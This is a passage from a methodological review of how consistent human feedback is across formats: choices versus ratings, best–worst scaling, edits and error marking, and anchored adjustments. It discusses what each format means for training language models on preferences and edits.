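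### Seven tasks with scores and choices

Shah and colleagues also tested whether people make fewer errors when choosing between items than when giving numbers. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 online workers and randomly assigned each worker to give either numbers or choices. They then turned the numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Median time choosing | Median time scoring |
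|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

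Choosing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, and by a wide margin for circles and piano notes. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Results were mixed on those two tasks, which are the most like judging a chatbot. Choosing took less than 64% of the time scoring took in six of the seven tasks.

No worker repeated a task, so the experiment didn't measure consistency within workers, and we can't tell how much of the extra error in scores came from occasion noise.

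For three tasks, the researchers estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. In all three, choices gave a more accurate order of the items than scores did. For the number of spelling mistakes, the two formats gave about equally accurate estimates of the values, even though the scores had produced slightly more errors. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, recommends collecting a few answers in both formats on items with known values and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

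### Best–worst scaling

Comparing every item with every other item takes a lot of labels, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs. In best–worst scaling, a rater sees a small set, usually four items, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, we know the result of five of the six comparisons, and only the order of B and C is missing. The usual score for an item is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

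Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with their nine-point scale on all 3,207 English words and phrases. They collected the same number of labels with each, equivalent to 20 per term. They then split each set of labels randomly in half, calculated scores from both halves and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was .98 for best–worst scaling and .95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached .95 with about 30% as many labels as the rating scale.

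The saving is smaller than the label counts suggest, because each best–worst label involves reading four terms. At the point where the methods were equally reliable, each half of the rating data contained ten readings of each term, and the best–worst data contained twelve. Reading a word takes almost no time, but reading four chatbot answers takes several minutes, so the number of readings may matter more than the number of labels when comparing chatbot answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure the effort that each method required.

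The advantage was larger for difficult phrases. On 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was .79 for best–worst scaling and .17 for ratings. These phrases probably have similar true values, so small differences in how people use a scale can easily change their order.

The random halves mostly contained labels from different people, so the result is about consistency between raters. Part of the advantage must come from removing differences in how generously workers score, which would exist even if every worker repeated every score exactly. Kiritchenko and Mohammad retested only the ratings, so their experiment did not measure how often a worker would pick a different best or worst term a few days later.

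### Summaries and translations

Evaluations of automatic summaries don't have a consistent winner. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, asked people either to rate summaries from 1 to 7 or to rank five summaries of the same article. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared a five-point scale with best–worst choices on two collections of news articles. Both studies then calculated how well the average scores of the summarising systems agreed between separate groups of raters:

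| Quality judged | Choices or rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .98 | .96 |
| Lack of repetition | .91 | .95 |
| Factual consistency, CNN/DailyMail | .88 | .46 |
| Factual consistency, XSum | .90 | .93 |

Steen and Markert think rankings did worse on repetition because most summaries had none, and raters, who weren't allowed to declare ties, had to invent an order. Tang and colleagues found the opposite for similar summaries. Best–worst choices were much more reliable in the CNN/DailyMail collection, where many summaries scored 4 or 5. They suggest that having to choose made raters look for differences they would otherwise have overlooked.

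Both explanations could be right. Two summaries with no repetition are equal on that quality, so any ranking a rater is forced to make is arbitrary. But two mostly accurate summaries may differ in a detail that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. Forced choices would then be useful when differences are small but real, and harmful when there is an exact tie, though neither study tested this directly.

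These correlations again measure agreement between raters. Tang and colleagues also asked 43 workers, without warning, to redo their work a week later. The workers' ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale, which is a lot when two random scores would differ by about 1.6. Tang and colleagues report no matching figure for best–worst choices, so the retest can't show which format makes a worker more consistent.

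In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of seeing two translations together from the effect of having to choose between them. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or rated which of two translations was better on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

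Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects agreement for chance, was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German when translators marked errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors in two translations side by side raised it to 0.25 and 0.36, while simply choosing between the two raised it to 0.24 for both language pairs. So seeing both translations helped most when translators also marked errors. Compared with marking one translation at a time, simple choices took about 60% less time per translation, and side-by-side marking took about 20% more.

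Song and colleagues also checked whether a translator who marked an error in one translation marked the same error when it appeared in another. For pairs shown side by side, this consistency was 68% for Chinese to English and 79% for English to German, up from 27% and 45% when translators marked one translation at a time. This is consistency within raters, but not a retest, because the translators were marking two different texts and could see both at once. Consistency also rose by nearly 20 percentage points for translations that never appeared together. Comparing translations may have sharpened the translators' standards, or they may have improved with practice, since they did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

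### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues report that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct choices about 60% of the time. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, worked out which answer in each of 500 pairs had the higher score, and compared that with choices collected separately. The breakdown is less dramatic:

| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
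| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involves ties. Equal scores are common on a seven-point scale, especially when about 80% of the answers score above 4, so a rater with a slight preference may be unable to show it in the ratings. When both formats produced a definite preference, they agreed 66% of the time.

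The study didn't retest people within a format, so the 60% also includes ordinary inconsistency and disagreement between raters. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between the two formats was 63.1%. Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater, so the 60% alone is not evidence that people hold different preferences when they rate and when they choose.

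Some signs point to a real format effect. For one pair of answers, people who chose between them preferred one for its density, while people who gave ratings penalised the same answer for being too dense. Constructed preferences would produce this kind of shift, but a few examples can't show how common it is.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers to new questions. When people judged the selected answers by choosing, the model trained on choices improved the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the model trained on ratings. When people gave ratings instead, the improvements were about 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. With 553 questions, the first difference is roughly two standard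 errors and the second could easily be due to chance, so the results suggest but don't establish that models do better when judged in the format they were trained on.

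## Edits, corrections and error marking

A choice between two answers doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one. Raters can give more detail by working on the text itself. In a rewrite, they change whatever they like until the output satisfies them. In a span correction, they replace only the faulty words, such as a wrong date. In error marking, they highlight the faulty words without fixing them, and may also note how serious each error is. All three tasks involve more decisions than choosing between two answers, so raters have more ways to be inconsistent when they repeat a task.

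### What counts as the same edit

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899 and is located in the city of Paris." On Monday, a rater corrects the year to 1889. On Thursday, the same rater misses the wrong year but finds the sentence wordy and shortens the ending to "is in Paris".

| | Monday | Thursday | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer need editing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
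| Where? | The year | The ending | No |
| How? | Corrects a fact | Removes four words | No |
| Which version is better? | The edited one | The edited one | Yes |

A rater who edits the same text twice may change entirely different words each time. A researcher who records only that the edited version beat the original will find this rater perfectly consistent, even though comparing the changed words would show no agreement.

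Different edits aren't necessarily a fault, since a sentence can have several good corrections. *ErAConD* (2021), a dataset of grammar corrections in conversations, deals with this by having annotators review each other's corrections and counting the sentences they leave unchanged. The same check would work for one person reviewing their own earlier edits. The rater above might accept Monday's version but notice the wrong year in Thursday's.

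Agreement on direction is almost guaranteed, because people rarely save a change they think makes the text worse. A harder test is to look for reversals, where a rater changes "large" to "big" one day and "big" to "large" on another. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) allows for such reversals in its theory. Suppose a user changes A to B 30% of the time when shown A, and B to A 10% of the time when shown B. If the model writes A and B equally often, 75% of the edits between them favour B and 25% favour A, although each edit looks decisive on its own.

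Misra and colleagues assume that the ratio of the two rates, here three to one, equals the ratio of the probabilities that an ideal model would give to B and A. The pairs then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower scores for text that needs more editing. They didn't test this assumption on people.

### A two-month retest of error marking

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of marking errors in English-to-German translations. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators highlight each error, label it minor or major, and score the passage from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), specially trained annotators also assign each error a category, such as style or terminology. A formula then deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Annotators from both groups annotated the same documents again two months later.

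| Same annotator, two months apart | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Agreement on whether a passage had any error | 69.6% | 61.9% |

Both schemes had much lower correlations than the average of .78 in Ashton's review of professionals. This may be partly because most of the translations were good, with about one marked error for every two passages, so there was little real variation in quality for the scores to reflect.

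Kocmi and colleagues say that ESA had higher scores throughout, but Kendall's tau was lower for ESA than for MQM. Kendall's tau is based on whether pairs of passages stay in the same order, regardless of the size of the gap between them. The conflict might arise because Pearson correlation can depend heavily on a few very bad passages, or there might be an error in the table. ESA's higher Pearson correlation also may not be due to the marking, because ESA annotators chose their scores directly while the MQM scores were calculated with a formula.

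Kocmi and colleagues call the measure in the last row recall, but it is higher for major errors alone (about 82% in both schemes), even though those are rarer. We would expect this if the measure were simple agreement, which also counts passages left unmarked both times. If errors fell at random at the average rate, chance agreement would be about 52%, and kappa would be roughly 0.35 for ESA and 0.2 for MQM.

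Agreement fell further when Kocmi and colleagues looked at where the errors were and what kind they were:

| What matched after two months | Share of marked errors |
|---|---|
| Some overlap in the marked words | 29.3% |
| Overlap and severity | 16.9% |
| Overlap, severity and category | 11.6% |

The paper's text attributes these figures to MQM, but the caption attributes them to ESA. The text is almost certainly right, because ESA annotators don't assign categories. The text also gives 8.4% as the figure for matching severity and category, but in the table this is the figure for matching severity and subcategory.

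Oddly, annotators agreed less with themselves than with other people. The Pearson correlation between different groups was 0.482 for ESA and 0.281 for MQM. A person's stable tastes should normally make their own two sets of scores at least as similar as two strangers' scores. The annotators may have taken less care the second time, in which case the retest understates their usual consistency.

### A retest of people who correct translations

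*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) retested both correcting and marking. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on machine translations of English talks into German, with 15 sentences repeated to measure consistency.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Same rater | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 0.820 | 0.542 |
| Marking | 0.522 | 0.201 |

Even with only ten raters, the gap between 0.820 and 0.522 is almost three standard errors. But these figures compare only the share of words that a rater changed or marked in each sentence, so someone who first replaced two words at the start of a sentence and later two different words at the end would count as perfectly consistent. Participants were also told that sentences would reappear and were asked to be consistent. The whole task took two to four and a half hours, excluding breaks, so they could easily have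 remembered some of their earlier corrections.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable retest of people who edit chatbot answers. They could well be less consistent, because a chatbot answer is usually longer than a sentence and the editor has no source text to check it against.

Kreutzer and colleagues also found signs that people make some edits only because they were asked to correct. Participants left 26% of sentences untouched when marking, but only 3 out of more than 1,000 when correcting. Some of the difference arose because the marking tool couldn't show missing words or wrong word order, but participants also rewrote translations that were already accurate and fluent. So in as many as a quarter of the pairs, the editor might have found no fault in the original if asked only to mark errors.

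Editors also left real errors uncorrected. In one sentence the translation system had changed the name of the software "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after editing. Kreutzer and colleagues think editors overlook such mistakes when more obvious ones need attention. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, so fatigue could add variation too, though they didn't measure that.

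The marks were useful despite low agreement. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system on them by rewarding unmarked words and penalising marked ones, and its error rate against reference translations fell from 58.6 to 57.4, the same improvement as with corrections. Random marks lowered it to 58.1, so a little under half the gain didn't depend on where people had put their marks.

### Turning edits into training data

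The simplest way to learn from an edit is imitation, which means training the model to write the edited version. Developers can also record the edited version as preferred to the original. They can use such pairs to train a reward model, or to train the language model directly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other. They can also train the model to reduce the amount of editing its output needs.

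Inconsistent edits affect these methods differently. Training the model to imitate Thursday's edit of the Eiffel Tower sentence would teach it the wrong year. From the preference pair, it would learn only that the shorter sentence is better than the longer one, which is true.

Misra and colleagues tested this difference with a language model playing the user. It had hidden preferences, such as wanting summaries to be brief and in bullet points. A "strong" user made edits to satisfy all of them, while a "weak" user dealt with a random selection each time, much like a rater who notices different faults on different days. The trained models then wrote for strong users, who edited the results. The table gives the amount of editing relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better:

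| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation reduced editing by 43% when the training edits were complete but by less than 2% when they were partial. DPO did better with partial edits, but with complete ones it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit, and the researchers had to trim the output, so some of these differences may reflect unstable training. For emails, partial edits did little harm to either method alone.

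The weak user's preferences never changed, so the experiment included incomplete edits but not contradictory ones. An older theory covers edits that make things worse.

### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems whose users respond to each output with a somewhat better one, though not necessarily the best possible. If U is the value of an output to the user, they describe the quality of the feedback by

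U(edited) − U(shown) ≥ α × (U(best) − U(shown)) − ξ

Here α is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and ξ is an allowance for edits that fall short. Suppose an answer is worth 60 points and the best possible answer is worth 100. An edit that raises it to 70 closes a quarter of the gap, so α is 0.25 and ξ is 0. If a careless edit on another day lowers it to 58, ξ must be 12 to keep α at 0.25.

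Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on how far the system's outputs fall short of the best ones, on average, after T rounds:

average shortfall ≤ (average ξ)/α + C/(α√T)

C is a constant that depends on the problem. The second term shrinks as feedback accumulates, but the first doesn't unless the allowance for bad edits shrinks too.

Another version of the result requires only that edits help on average. If the user above makes the good edit and the careless one equally often, the average gain is 4 points, or a tenth of the gap, so α is 0.1 and no allowance is needed. The limit on the expected shortfall is two and a half times as high as when the user always makes the good edit, but it still falls towards zero. So under this theory, occasion noise in edits slows learning but doesn't prevent it, as long as the edits improve the text on average. The proof assumes that an output's value is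 a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong simplification for chatbot answers. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extended the approach to experts who make only small local improvements, and sought to minimise the experts' effort.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether such feedback improves on the original, using records of 16 students searching with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new list with the original, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the rest involved no change. About one in seven of the changes in quality was therefore for the worse. People who deliberately rewrite a text probably make it worse less often.

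### Feedback on individual words

Most edits leave most of the text unchanged, and some training methods use this. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) used changes that doctors and scribes had made to AI-written medical notes during their normal work. Their method, SALT, lines up the two versions, then makes deleted words less probable and kept or added words more probable. If someone changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", SALT penalises "takes", "one" and "daily" but not "patient" or "aspirin".

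SALT scored 58.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the edited notes, compared with 57.8 for plain imitation. In a separate test with a small model, SALT scored 39.4 and DPO at most 37.9. Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO does worse because it penalises the whole original, including the many words that the editor kept. SALT's advantages are small, but the explanation makes sense when only about 6% of the words differ.

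Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a user was fixing an error or expressing a personal preference. A doctor's habitual wording is a stable pattern worth learning if the notes are for that doctor. In *PePe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) modelled users' preferences in translation by adding parameters for each user to a model trained on users' own edits. This model outperformed the others they tried, which suggests that editing habits are steady enough to learn.

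In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected false statements in a model's answers about images. The researchers collected about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 2.65 corrections each, and gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others in training. The headline result, a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, covers only false statements about objects. The share of answers containing these fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, while the share containing any kind of false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a 26% reduction.

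Training on an ordinary question-answering dataset, without the corrections, had already lowered that share to 65.1%, which was about half of the total improvement. Giving extra weight to the corrected words made a difference of only 2 percentage points, or 3 of the 146 test answers.

Training on 200 corrections worked about as well as training on roughly ten times as many rankings of whole answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to corrections being less ambiguous. They compared the trained models, so the result doesn't show how consistently people corrected or ranked answers. A correction also identifies the words at fault, which even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't do.

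### Whether the edited version is better

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, describe edits as reliable preferences "by construction", because editors know that the new version should be better when they create it. This is a fair argument about what editors intend, but it doesn't guarantee that they succeed. A blind comparison some days later, with the original and the edit in random order, would show how often editors still prefer their own version. Having other people make the same comparison would help to detect bias, since an editor could consistently overrate their own wording.

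The pairs also leave out everything the editor didn't change. In the two translation datasets that Berger and colleagues used, editors had left 6.4% of the German sentences and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. An untouched sentence may be excellent, or it may have a minor fault that the editor decided wasn't worth fixing, a decision that could easily differ from day to day. Training by imitation can still use these sentences, and Berger and colleagues got their best results by training on imitation first and then on preferences.

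*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 14,461 edited chatbot answers. One group of people wrote comments on the answers, and another edited the answers to address those comments. Early on, editors often ignored the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. The researchers classed these as bad edits and had the answers edited again. On average, the bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters, while the replacements lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors cut text partly because deleting is easier than writing. If so, counting every edit as an improvement would teach a model to prefer short answers partly because they were easier for editors to produce.

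Wang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to prefer the replacement edits to both the bad edits and the unedited answers. This suited their goal of training a model that follows comments. The developer of a personal writing assistant, however, would want to learn the editor's own opinion.

Even a correct preference for the edited version can lose its value as models improve. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to train a newer translation system on human edits of older systems' output. The newer system's own translations were already better than the edited ones in most respects, but worse in a few, such as following the house style. For English to Hindi, DPO on the old edits produced no detectable improvement, and imitation raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points.

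Dhaipule and colleagues' own method is designed to make both old versions less probable, especially the unedited one, while keeping the new system close to its own translations. It raised the pass rate by 14.9 points according to an AI judge and 13.8 according to professional translators, but lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 3.5 points respectively.

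## Adjustments from a starting point

In an adjustment, a rater moves a displayed value or setting from a starting point until it seems right. A volunteer in a vision experiment may turn a dial until two lights look equally bright. In a health survey, someone may consider shorter and shorter healthy lives until one seems no better than ten years of illness. A person training a robot may move a slider towards whichever of two movements they prefer, and a translator may correct the errors that a program has marked in a text.

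In each case the rater sees a starting value, forms an impression of the item, moves the value in the direction that seems right, and decides when to stop. An ordinary slider without a preset value has no starting value. The rater's impression can vary between occasions in any format, but when there is a starting value, the stopping point also depends on it. Suppose a rater thinks any score from 62 to 78 would be fair for an answer. If the screen first shows 40 and they raise the score only until it seems fair, they stop at 62. If it first shows 95 and they lower the score in the same way, they stop at 78. Psychologists call this influence of the starting value anchoring.

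### A model of anchoring

A simple model treats the final answer as a weighted average:

y = (1 − k) × start + k × (true value + noise)

The true value is the rater's own long-run average when there is no start, and the noise is occasion noise. The parameter k is the share of the distance from the start to their impression that the rater moves. The start has no influence if k is 1, and the rater leaves the rating at the start if k is 0.

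Suppose k is 0.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 70% of each fluctuation reaches the answer, so the variation between occasions falls to 7 points. But the answer is also off by 30% of the gap between the start and the true value. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variation squared:

| Gap between start and true value | Bias | Variation between occasions | Squared error |
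|---|---|---|---|
| No start shown | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 points | 0 | 7 | 49 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 85 |
| About 24 | 7.1 | 7 | 100 |
| 30 | 9 | 7 | 130 |

A starting point therefore makes this rater's answers more accurate if it is within about 24 points of the true value, and less accurate if it is further away. In general, the break-even distance is the standard deviation of the noise times √((1 + k)/(1 − k)).

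Moving only part of the way can be reasonable. If the starts are typically about 15 points off and the rater's own impression is typically 10 points off, the impression should get a little over twice as much weight as the start, so a k of 0.7 gives close to the smallest possible error. Partial movement becomes a problem when raters move just as little from a bad start.

A retest with the same starting scores can't reveal the bias, because the bias is the same both times. It can even make useless starting scores look helpful. Suppose the true values of many answers and the rater's noise each have a standard deviation of 10, and a faulty program proposes starting scores that are unrelated to quality and have a standard deviation of 20. These starting scores would raise the rater's retest correlation from 0.50 to 0.63 but lower the correlation between the rater's scores and the true values from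 0.71 to 0.60.

Randomising the start reveals its influence on the result. If an answer averages 60 when the start is 40 and 72 when the start is 80, a 40-point change in the start has moved the result by 12 points, so 1 − k is 0.3. But randomising doesn't remove the influence. If the starts average 50, an answer with a true value of 80 will average 71, and one with a true value of 20 will average 29. If the starts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the variation between occasions also rises to about 11 points, which is more than with no start.

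### Thresholds in perception and image quality

Psychologists have long used the method of adjustment to find thresholds, such as the faintest light a person can see. Participants change the stimulus themselves until they can barely detect it. In a forced-choice test, they must instead say which of two displays contains the stimulus, so every answer is right or wrong.

*Are you sure?*, a study of visual detection, describes forced choice as the gold standard because it removes the participant's criterion for having seen something. Forced choice is slow, since half of all guesses are correct, and researchers typically use 30 to 40 trials to find one threshold. Adjustment is quicker, but participants still decide for themselves what counts as "only just" visible. Someone who is more cautious on Thursday than on Monday will set a different threshold even if their eyesight hasn't changed.

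The method can make a large difference to the result. *New task–new results?* measured how far someone's gaze can turn away before an observer stops feeling looked at. The same 18 observers had an average threshold of 5.2° with the method of adjustment and 3.3° with the method of constant stimuli, in which the researchers choose the gaze directions and observers judge each one. The correlation between the two thresholds was 0.03, but with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't show which method was at fault, since the two could measure different things or one could be very noisy.

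Retesting each method would help to decide between them. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* reports a retest of a staircase, a procedure that makes each stimulus easier or harder depending on previous answers. The thresholds of 25 people correlated at 0.78 between sessions, and their average hardly changed. This is a reasonable standard for an adjustment method.

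Researchers in image compression use adjustment to find out how far they can compress a picture before people notice. In *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023), the original and the compressed version alternate in the same place on the screen, eight times a second, so that any difference between them appears as a flicker. Participants use a slider to adjust the amount of compression until they can just see flicker in at least three separate regions, and then click on those regions. The clicks let researchers check the response, which they couldn't do from the slider position alone.

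The same flicker can serve as a forced-choice test. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which participants see a still image beside a flickering one and say which doesn't flicker. The slider lets researchers collect thresholds from large numbers of people online, whereas laboratory studies have used a step-by-step search for each person.

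*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) describes a small earlier experiment in which the flicker test was about twice as sensitive as an ordinary side-by-side comparison. But the flicker test took place in a laboratory and the comparison online, and flicker makes differences easier to see whatever the response format. A more sensitive test also isn't necessarily more repeatable, so this result provides little evidence about adjustment itself.

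### Trading years of life

Health economists use adjustment to measure how people value states of health. In a time trade-off, people compare ten years in poor health with a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer or computer changes the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. If that happens at six years, the state of poor health has a value of 0.6. In a standard gamble, people adjust a risk of death instead of length of life. On a visual analogue scale, they simply mark a position on a line between the worst and best health imaginable.

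In *Influenced from the start*, Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016) measured how much the starting offer in the trade-off affects people's answers. They randomly assigned 484 Norwegians to one of 11 starting offers, equivalent to values from 0 to 1, and asked each person to value eight health states in an online survey. Moving the start from 0 to 1 raised the answers by 0.37 on average, or by 0.19 when the researchers excluded 73 people whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task. These effects correspond to k values of 0.63 and 0.81 in the model.

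The lower figure may be too low. People with low starts were more likely to meet the criteria for exclusion, one of which was rating every state as no better than death. A low start could produce those ratings through anchoring, so the exclusions may have removed some anchoring along with the misunderstanding. Leaving out answers that accepted the first offer reduced the effect by only about 0.03, so it doesn't come mainly from people accepting that offer to finish quickly.

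A straight line describes these results only roughly. In the stricter sample, the average value rose from 0.08 when the start was 0 to 0.29 when it was 0.6, then levelled off to 0.26 when it was 1. Perhaps people paid less attention to starts that seemed far too high. Each group had only 21 to 48 people, so the exact shape is uncertain.

The order of the eight states and the distances between them hardly depended on the start, which is reassuring for anyone who only needs a ranking. The model predicts this. If two states have the same start, subtracting one answer from the other cancels the start and leaves k times the true difference. All 11 groups could therefore agree on distances that were a fifth to a third too small.

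Augestad and colleagues think random starts are a definite improvement on a single fixed one, though they warn that values for mild states will still be too low and those for severe states possibly too high. The range of starting points also matters. *Community-Based Values for 2009 Pandemic Influenza A H1N1 Illnesses* describes a survey that first asked people whether they would give up a random amount of life to avoid an illness. The amount was between 2 days and 2 months for ordinary flu, and between 2 weeks and a year for flu that put them in hospital. If the first offer influenced the final answers, the higher range for hospital would have exaggerated the difference between the two illnesses.

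Retests of these methods have had mixed results. *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, by Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues, reports on 226 people in Indonesia who were interviewed twice, two weeks apart. The average time trade-off value rose by only 0.042, and for 82 of 86 health states the change wasn't statistically significant. But each person valued ten states, so there were only about 26 people per state, too few to detect anything but a large change. The average can also stay the same when individuals' values change in opposite directions.

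The same people repeated 72.5% of their choices between pairs of states. Purba and colleagues consider the trade-off more stable because the relative importance of different health problems shifted in the choices but not in the trade-offs. This is reasonable evidence about the population's values, but it doesn't show that individuals were more consistent when trading years than when choosing, since the study reports the percentage of identical answers only for choices.

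Results from studies that followed individuals look less encouraging. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* reports Kendall's tau-a, which would be 1 if the order had stayed the same. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 for the visual analogue scale, 0.22 to 0.38 for the time trade-off and 0.25 to 0.37 for the standard gamble, so no method clearly did better. Tied answers lower this measure, and people who favour round numbers produce many ties.

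Adults did better in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, where 21 people repeated a standard gamble after three to four weeks. The intraclass correlation was 0.67. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure also falls when all the scores shift. However, six of the 21 changed their minds about which of the two worst states was worse.

In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, people valued pregnancy outcomes twice, 3 to 16 days apart. Agreement between the two sets of answers was substantial for the visual analogue scale but only moderate for the time trade-off. Adjusting from a starting point therefore doesn't guarantee more repeatable answers than a plain rating. In a time trade-off, people have to imagine giving up years of life, and this extra difficulty may add more noise than the fixed start removes.

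### A slider between two robot movements

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink and asked them to indicate their preference with a slider. One end (+1) meant a strong preference for the first movement, the other (−1) meant a strong preference for the second, and the middle meant no preference. The researchers assume that people move the slider in proportion to how much better one movement is, up to a limit. That limit differs between people, because some use the ends of the slider readily and others save them for extreme cases.

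If the slider's handle starts in the middle, anchoring does little harm. Someone who moves it only 70% of the way will understate every preference, but the starting point will never put them on the wrong side. A learning method that estimates how each person uses the slider can also correct for much of this understatement. Starting the handle near one end would be worse, because it could turn a slight preference for one movement into a slight preference for the other.

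Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the noise in the slider positions at a standard deviation of 0.35. If all of that were occasion noise, two settings for the same pair would differ by about 0.4 on average, a fifth of the slider's length. Someone whose usual position was 0.3 would favour the wrong movement 16% of the time and choose the exact middle another 8%. But the 0.35 also includes any error in the model of people's preferences, and the researchers suspect the model is inaccurate. Their main experiments didn't repeat any pairs to separate the two.

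Despite the noise, in two experiments with 18 and 14 people, a model trained on ten slider settings predicted a person's later answers better than one trained on ten choices with an "about equal" option. The later answers in the main test were also slider settings, which may have favoured the slider model. People weren't clearly happier with the resulting robot movements, and they found choosing slightly easier than using the slider. The slider also did better in the main simulations, but those used noise of 0.1, less than a third of the figure for real people.

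### Error marks from a machine

Developers can save raters work by having a machine make the first attempt. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried this with Error Span Annotation, in which people highlight errors before giving a score. The organisers of a large annual translation contest chose the unassisted method for their human evaluation, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). In the assisted version, a program built on GPT-4 marks errors first. Translators then remove, change or add marks and decide on the score themselves. Some of them repeated the work two months later:

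| Spearman correlation, same translator | Without machine marks | With machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Score the translator gave | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Score calculated from the marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

The second row is weak evidence of better judgement, because a translator who left every machine mark alone on both occasions would have a perfect correlation. The first row is more informative, since translators chose those scores. But the same machine marks on both occasions could have influenced those scores in the same way, and in the model, even irrelevant starting points can raise a retest correlation.

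The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7 when translators saw the machine's error marks. The translators may have anchored on those marks, or the marks may have corrected scores that were too high. Translators working alone marked only 0.45 errors per passage. Kocmi and colleagues report that experts in an earlier evaluation marked 3.37 per passage in translations from the same set, so the unassisted translators probably missed many errors. With the machine's help, translators marked 1.63 errors per passage, and their scores agreed better with the experts' scores.

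One clear warning sign is that both the program and the assisted translators ranked GPT-4's translations first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the same underlying model as the program.

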